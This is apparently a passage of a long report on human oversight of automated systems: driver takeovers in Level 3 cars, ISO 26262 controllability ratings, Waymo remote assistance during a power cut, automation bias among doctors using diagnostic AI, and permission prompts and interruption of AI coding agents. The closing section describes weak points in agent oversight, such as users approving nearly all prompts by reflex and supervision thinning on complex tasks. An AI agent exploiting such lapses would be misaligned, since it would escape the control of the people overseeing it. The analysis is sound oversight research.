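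The figure for handheld devices points to a limit on what designers can do. A car can switch off its own screen when it issues a takeover request, but it cannot switch off a phone or close a paperback, and the driver has to put either down before steering. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not be permitted to use handheld devices if takeovers may be urgent. Lawmakers have to make that rule and drivers have to follow it, so it is a form of control exercised during use.

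Drivers with a longer time budget take longer to resume control, partly because they have time to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. In one experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average, but they may have been able to do it in five. A long takeover time may mean that the driver couldn't respond sooner or that he saw no reason to, and the average combines both cases.

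Nearly all these results come from simulators, where drivers risk no injury. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, averaging only 1.14 seconds. This average is probably a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over, because those drivers were presumably testing the cars and already had their eyes on the road.

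A takeover request can also come too late for even a quick driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have reacted too late. A car with Regulation 157's waiting time has to keep driving safely after the request, which is much harder to build than a warning sound.

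### Hands on the wheel and an understanding of the traffic

Researchers agree that takeover time starts with the request but disagree about when it ends. Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret the usual endpoint, "the start of manual driving", in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the right button. Others end it at the first conscious input, which they usually define as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10 per cent.

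The choice matters because the situation affects the two times differently. The time people take to get their hands on the wheel varies little, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time to their first conscious input depends more on what is happening around the car. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

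Neither measure shows whether the driver understands the traffic. Suppose a car issues a request because its lane closes ahead. The driver puts down her magazine and has both hands on the wheel after a second and a half. After three seconds she starts to steer left. She has perceived the cones and understood that the lane is ending, which are the first two of Endsley's levels, but she hasn't looked in the mirror and seen the van coming up fast in the lane she is about to enter. Her takeover time was close to the average, but she would have been safer if she had taken six seconds and seen the van.

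Experiments support this worry. Zhang and colleagues cite several in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. They warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since people respond fastest in the most urgent situations. Liang and colleagues report that in one influential experiment, drivers given 7 seconds to take over, a common allowance in this research, still had low situation awareness.

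Hands on the wheel are therefore poor evidence that a handover has worked. A system that switched off as soon as it sensed them would leave the driver in charge when she can move the car but doesn't yet know where it should go. Eriksson's thesis describes an experiment with an even worse arrangement, in which the automation switched off without first issuing a takeover request. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control.

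### Why an average is the wrong basis for a design

Most drivers respond to a takeover request within a few seconds, but a few take much longer. As with the crews of the imagined reactor, a time budget that suits the typical driver is too short for the slow ones, who may crash.

In a large fleet, even a small share of slow responses leaves many takeover requests unanswered in time. If 100,000 cars each issue one request a week, drivers receive 5.2 million requests a year. If one in a thousand goes unanswered during the waiting time, 5,200 go unanswered each year, whatever the average response time. Stanton, quoted by the University of Southampton, says the challenge for designers is to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

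The published averages also leave out participants who never responded, because they have no takeover time, although they are the people the designer most needs to know about. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that nobody should use their results to decide what time budget is safe. The mean does carry some information about the spread, because conditions with longer average times also tend to have more variable times. But readers keep inferring too much from it. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely, but that figure is an average of averages and doesn't measure safety.

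Liang and colleagues conclude that giving every driver more time to take over helps only up to a point. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The right amount of time also depends on circumstances such as speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive time budget:

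time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The car would use its sensors and the driver-monitoring camera to predict how long this driver will need in this traffic, and add a margin. If the driver is holding a phone in dense traffic, the car would issue its request earlier. Across the studies compared, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budget was 6 seconds longer. Most of the budget is therefore for what comes after the driver's first input, or is a safety margin.

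The idea is sensible but has mostly not been put into practice. Predictions are likely to be worst for unusual drivers, who need them most. Detection distance also limits the time available. If the car detects a problem 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, the driver has five and a half seconds, whatever the camera shows. Better sensors and maps would give every driver more time, and Zhang and colleagues think engineers should work on those instead of new kinds of alert. Since no realistic waiting time is long enough for a sleeping driver, a Level 3 car needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre that works without the driver's help.

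### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

Carmakers have to decide how much to rely on drivers long before anyone runs a takeover experiment with the finished car. They do it with ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. For each malfunction, in each driving situation where it could cause harm, the maker picks three classes, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes:

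- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and expresses how likely the car is to be in that situation. Ordinary motorway driving gets the highest class.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It refers to what the driver can do, and not to what the car's electronics can do.

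A table in the standard combines the three into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. Level D requires the strictest development and testing methods and allows the fewest dangerous hardware failures. If the combination falls below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

A fault that makes the car steer out of its lane at motorway speed could kill people, and the car spends much of its driving time on motorways, so severity and exposure are both in the highest class. The required level then depends only on whether the driver can keep control. The standard's guidance gives rough percentages for the classes.

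| Drivers expected to avoid harm | Controllability | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99 per cent | C1 | B |
| At least 90 per cent, but fewer than 99 | C2 | C |
| Fewer than 90 per cent | C3 | D |

The more a maker trusts the driver, the less the standard requires of the design. Under the standard, lowering controllability by one class reduces those requirements exactly as much as lowering severity by one class. A maker can therefore get the same reduction by assuming that more drivers will cope as by making the crash less deadly.

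The rating in this example can drop from D to C in two ways. The engineers can limit how hard the faulty system can turn the wheel, so that an ordinary driver can overpower it, which costs money but makes the car safer. Or the team can raise its estimate of how many drivers would react in time, which lowers the rating at no cost and without changing the car. Boeing's assumption that pilots would promptly trim away an unwanted movement of the stabiliser had a similar effect on the rating of MCAS.

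If nearly every driver can deal with a fault by braking, it makes sense to spend the money on faults they can't deal with, but it is hard to know which faults those are. Synopsys' *What is ASIL*, from a company that sells software for developing such systems, criticizes the definitions for relying on words like "usually" and "probably", and asks whether the chance of meeting black ice is the same in Tahiti as in Canada. SAE published more explicit guidance on the three classes in 2015 and revised it in 2018.

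A maker can test its estimate by causing the fault while ordinary drivers are at the wheel, on a track or in a simulator. If 29 drivers in a row cope, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of all drivers would. It needs about 300 in a row to be equally confident that at least 99 per cent would. Few teams will run such a large test for every malfunction, so makers will usually rely on judgement when they assign the most optimistic class, which reduces the safety requirements the most.

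Judgements of controllability can be badly wrong when automation is involved. Eriksson's thesis cites a 1997 experiment in which more than a third of drivers failed to regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed, even though they were still steering for themselves. The percentages above put this fault firmly in C3, but a designer who pictured an alert driver with a foot near the brake might well have chosen C2.

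The choice is simpler at Level 3. A driver reading a magazine can't correct a sudden steering fault in time, because even the quickest response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 1.9 seconds, and a car can leave its lane in less. Such a fault belongs in C3 and requires level D. The maker may rely on the driver only for problems that leave time for a takeover request.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a system can also be unsafe when nothing malfunctions. The software in Tempe kept changing the pedestrian's label even though no component had broken. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the road.

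### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to receive a takeover request. Any human help comes from an operator in an office, who provides what the industry calls remote assistance. The car drives itself and sends the operator a query when its software can't determine, for instance, whether it may go round a parked lorry. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance.

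On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and that videos showed several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes requests confirmation from a person before the car proceeds. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, which is plausible, since police officers had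 to direct traffic. The company paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. A company has 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day they get 10 a minute, and no car waits. During a power outage they get 50 a minute, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. Although each assistant is working as fast as before, a new request now takes seven and a half minutes to reach one.

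The company could call in ten more people, which would raise the rate to 60 a minute and clear the backlog in half an hour, or change the software so that cars request help half as often, which would clear it in 20 minutes. Either kind of control would work here, but only the software change could already be in place when the power fails. Staffing for average demand fails for much the same reason as designing for the average driver, except that drivers are slow one at a time, while in a power cut every car sends its request to the same office within the same few minutes.

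Remote staff can help a driverless car interpret a confusing scene if the car can safely wait for an answer. They can't help it avoid an imminent crash, because sending the question, looking at the picture and sending back an answer takes too long. The car therefore has to handle every emergency on its own, and remote assistance is safe only if the car can stop or carry on without it. A stopped taxi can wait for an answer, but it can delay the vehicles behind it, including ambulances.

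Answering one car at a time may not clear a jam either. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed out in a comment on the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants handle each car in isolation. Waymo's instruction to the whole fleet to pull over came closer to what was needed, but a car hemmed in on all sides can't follow it.

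Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, Waymo is removing a human check because people could not keep up with the fleet's requests.

Whether this makes the streets safer depends on how often the assistants refused a crossing. If they approved almost every one, the check mostly added delay, and removing it makes almost no difference to safety. If they stopped even one car in a thousand from pulling out in front of somebody, the software now has to catch those cases itself. Waymo's account doesn't include the refusal rate, the number of requests or how long the cars waited.

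## Doctors who can overrule diagnostic AI

Diagnostic software examines a scan, a live video or a written case history and suggests where the doctor should look or what the patient may have. Usually nothing happens until a doctor acts on the suggestion, so the doctor can intervene just by rejecting it. The Patriot crews had about a minute at most, and the Lion Air pilots didn't know which function they were counteracting, but a doctor reading a scan can take the time to look again. If doctors still follow wrong advice under these conditions, making the software easier to override won't help them.

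Researchers can study this more directly than accident investigators can, by giving doctors incorrect advice and counting how many accept it.

### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that was presented to them as AI. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

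| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Even they were wrong more often than right when the software's suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. Someone who believes that has good reason to follow the software even when the image seems to contradict it. But they overrated the software, which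 was wrong in almost a quarter of the cases they saw.

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from the right ones helping. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that the error rate was far higher than in systems in clinical use. That makes the experiment a poor guide to how often radiologists go wrong in practice, but it also gave these radiologists more chances than usual to become suspicious.

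Experience protects doctors from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak spots in the brain's arteries. The inexperienced readers correctly rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software marked a false aneurysm. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 correctly in both cases. Doctors also defer to people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

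### Cancers the software does not mark

Software can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, first alone and then with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers caught a median of 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when using the software.

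On the 14 healthy cases where the software raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent when using it, up from 21 per cent when they read alone. A mark gives the reader a specific suggestion to examine and dismiss, which an unmarked image does not.

The researchers suggest that vendors tune their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding marks. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. These aims conflict because the easiest way to miss fewer cancers is to add more marks.

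Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a set of 60 cases where the software was wrong in 28, so the results don't show that the software makes readers worse overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without, and their average accuracy was higher with AI support.

### Faulty advice from language models

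A doctor can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis may take as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez offers this as one possible reason doctors gain less from such models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

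Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. This is an average over all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the faulty recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably even larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped the doctors, only that it didn't fully protect them from faulty advice.

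Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh's team suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but didn't test either explanation. If doctors were dismissing good advice, telling them to be more sceptical would make the problem worse.

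### How often the advice is wrong

The harm from wrong advice depends on the software as well as the doctor. As a share of all cases, it is roughly

share in which the advice is wrong × share of those the doctor would have got right alone × share of those in which the doctor gives way.

Suppose a doctor working alone would get 80 per cent of the software's wrong cases right, but defers to the software in half of those. Software that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, as in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, would then mislead the doctor in 12 cases out of 100, compared with fewer than one for software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

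*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial that resembles the second situation. The software displayed a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those, the pathologist did worse by adopting it. That is a tenth of the errors but 0.2 per cent of all readings, because the software was rarely wrong.

However, the three shares are probably not independent. People are worse at catching rare errors, as the investigators of the Tempe crash noted. More accurate software may therefore make doctors more likely to defer to it when it is wrong.

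A doctor also can't easily learn the error rate from her own patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody outside Epic had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor could have correctly rejected every false alert without discovering how many patients with sepsis had never triggered one.

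### Does using AI wear away a doctor's skill?

A doctor can reject wrong advice for a good reason only if they can judge the case without it. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use is therefore relevant, and colonoscopy has provided the most direct test of it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious tissue on the live video. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

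As Sánchez recounts, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a fall of about 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

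This before-and-after comparison gives good evidence that detection without AI was lower in the later period. It can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the patients, the season or something else at the centres may have changed too. Selection is a particular worry because, once a centre has the software, the procedures still done without it may involve patients with fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences they had recorded, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI in the same months would have controlled for the season and any general trend.

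Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to a system that searched with them. The effect on the patient is the same, but doctors who have become careless need a reminder or a change of routine, while those who have lost the skill need practice.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

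| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection after AI differed significantly from before. For the experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds of finding such a polyp ranged from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. This rules out a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The two studies also counted different things.

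Timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced doctors in their study also showed no measurable benefit from the software while using it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them each performed only roughly 20 procedures or fewer in that phase.

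Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists. The Polish result is enough to justify periodic checks of how well doctors perform without AI. Sánchez proposes such audits but says nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how large a decline they could detect.

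### Deciding how many people read each mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also used the software as decision support.

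The trial's final analysis appeared in 2026. It covers interval cancers, which come to light between one screening round and the next and include cancers that the readers missed. Sánchez gives these results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
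| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a range from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial needed to show only that the new arrangement was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it did. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but the difference is again small.

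The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced later or never. Sensitivity rises equally whether an extra cancer is dangerous, in which case finding it early may save a life, or would never have caused trouble, in which case finding it leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is genuine because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

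### Why sorting may work better than scepticism

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that a screening radiologist interprets hundreds of images a week, and that most show no sign of cancer. If she is required to stay sceptical of the software, she has to make the same mental effort on every image. Under MASAI's sorting rule, a second person reads the examinations most likely to need one, whether or not anyone feels sceptical. If the software wrongly gives a healthy woman a score of 10, the error adds some extra reading time.

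Sorting also makes cancers less rare among the remaining cases, which may make them easier to find. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more cancers when cancers are less common, but he doubts that sorting changes this much. If about 0.4 per cent of women have cancer and software removes half of the normal cases, the rate among the rest rises only to 0.8 per cent.

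MASAI's rule concentrated the cancers far more. A 44 per cent cut in workload lowers the average from two readings per examination to about 1.12, so roughly 12 per cent of examinations had two readers. In a Norwegian study, the software version that MASAI used gave 87 per cent of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. If the Swedish share was similar, radiologists found about 48 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the group with two readers, compared with about one per 1,000 in the rest.

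The weakness of the arrangement is in that larger group, where one radiologist reads each examination, cancers are very rare, and the software has rated the risk as low. The readers in Taib's experiment missed more cancers when the software had failed to mark them, even though 40 of their 60 cases were cancers. In the Norwegian study, 55 per cent of interval cancers had scores below 10 and would have had a single reader under the Swedish rule. The MASAI results suggest that any extra misses in this group were too few to cancel the gains elsewhere.

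The trial tested sorting and decision support together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also compared them with ordinary double reading, not with radiologists trained to distrust the software. The case for sorting over scepticism therefore rests partly on argument rather than direct evidence. Still, a large randomised trial supports the sorting arrangement as a whole, while Qazi's trial gives little reason to rely on trained scepticism.

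Another design hides the software's result from radiologists until they have recorded their own assessments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the software's risk score passed a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the radiologists didn't see the score during the first reading, it couldn't lead them to dismiss a suspicion at that stage. This protects their independent judgement, but two radiologists must still read every mammogram.

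### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested several safeguards when his results came out, including showing the system's confidence level and teaching users how it reaches its results. Researchers have since tested some of them.

Explanations have worked poorly so far. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction and don't reproduce how the model reached it. These explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing.

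A citation seems better, because the doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 dermatology doctors and a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

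The average hid a large difference in how doctors treated wrong advice. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so a doctor whom the model had already persuaded may have read the source more generously. But the model was right more often when doctors judged that a source supported it, so a doctor who ignored the citations would also lose some of the benefit.

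There is better evidence for confidence displays. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light. The ratings came from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

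This is a useful gain, but the trial can't show which part of the display produced it. Researchers also inserted the errors deliberately. Other models may easily spot such errors but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, and then the light would be green. A rating beside each suggestion also wouldn't help with the cancers in Taib's experiment, because the software made no suggestion for them.

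Many people recommend that doctors decide before they see the advice, so that they have their own view to defend. Every doctor in Chanda's study did so, and they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether deciding first reduced the damage. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, so doctors don't have to decide first to benefit from AI. To find out whether deciding first protects doctors from wrong advice, researchers would have to give both groups the same wrong advice and compare how many right answers each group loses.

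## Permission prompts and stop commands for AI agents

Unlike the diagnostic software that doctors consult, an AI agent acts on its own suggestions unless somebody stops it. The user gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a program that fails a test. The language model writes a tool call, which is a request to read a file, run a command, open a web page or send a message. Conventional software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call. The loop continues until the model outputs a completion message or a question, or the user interrupts it.

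Most published figures on how people supervise agents concern Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that the agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, which is short enough for a user to watch easily. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

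### What the user has to work with

The user has five main means of control. Engineers build part of each one, and the user has to supply the rest.

| Means | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The agent pauses before it runs a command or changes a file | The user reads the command and approves or refuses it |
| Limits on files and networks | The operating system blocks changes outside one folder and connections to the internet | The user decides which folders and sites to open up |
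| Log | The software records each command and its result | Somebody reads the record |
| Interruption | A key or a command halts the agent | The user notices the problem and knows which key or command works |
| Undo | The software keeps earlier versions of files | The user checks the result while the earlier version still exists |

Limits on an agent's file and network access come closest to pure control by design because they work even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a permission prompt achieves nothing if the user approves it without reading.

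After an agent prompts for permission, it waits for an answer, so the user can take an hour to think about a command if necessary. A user who relies on a stop command has to interrupt the agent while it is working. Since a single deletion takes a fraction of a second, the user can usually prevent only the later steps in a series.

By default, Claude Code can read files but asks before changing them or running most commands. Anthropic later added a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can work without asking. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sandbox allows changes inside the project folder and denies network access unless the user permits it. The sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use. But it takes effort to maintain, because the user has to configure each new capability. Tasks that need network access also weaken the isolation.

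*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of treating it as a consequence of how capable the model is. On this view, whether an agent that sorts email can also delete it would be a design decision.

A good interruption mechanism should let the user do more than shut the system down. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need to see what an automated process is doing and which interventions are possible, and be able to start, end and sometimes reverse an intervention quickly. Unlike an emergency stop, such an intervention lets the system resume afterwards. Herrmann also thinks intervention should be the exception, and that if people have to correct a system repeatedly, somebody should reconfigure or replace it.

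### How often people approve

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August.

These numbers alone don't show that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people are still reading, we need to know how often they approve the harmful ones.

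Some indirect evidence suggests that users approve prompts by reflex. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan just to get the work done differently. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The blogger thezvi likewise writes in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people clicked yes mostly without thinking.

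Anthropic's February study offers a more favourable interpretation. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, a user keeps control by being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action.

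That is a sensible way to supervise a competent colleague, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A user who approves each step can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. With the prompts switched off, the user can object while the agent is working only by interrupting it. So interruptions could rise even if people paid the same amount of attention as before, or somewhat less. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the same figures less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

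Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have supervised less closely, or the agent may have needed less correction.

The study also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may be checking least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. However, Claude made these classifications from individual calls and couldn't detect whether a person checked the work later.

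Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the evidence more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything. Both interpretations can be true, even of the same person, who may click through 50 prompts without reading them and then examine the finished program carefully. But control depends on how often people who watch this way catch a harmful action in time, which the February study doesn't measure.

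### A dangerous command among the prompts

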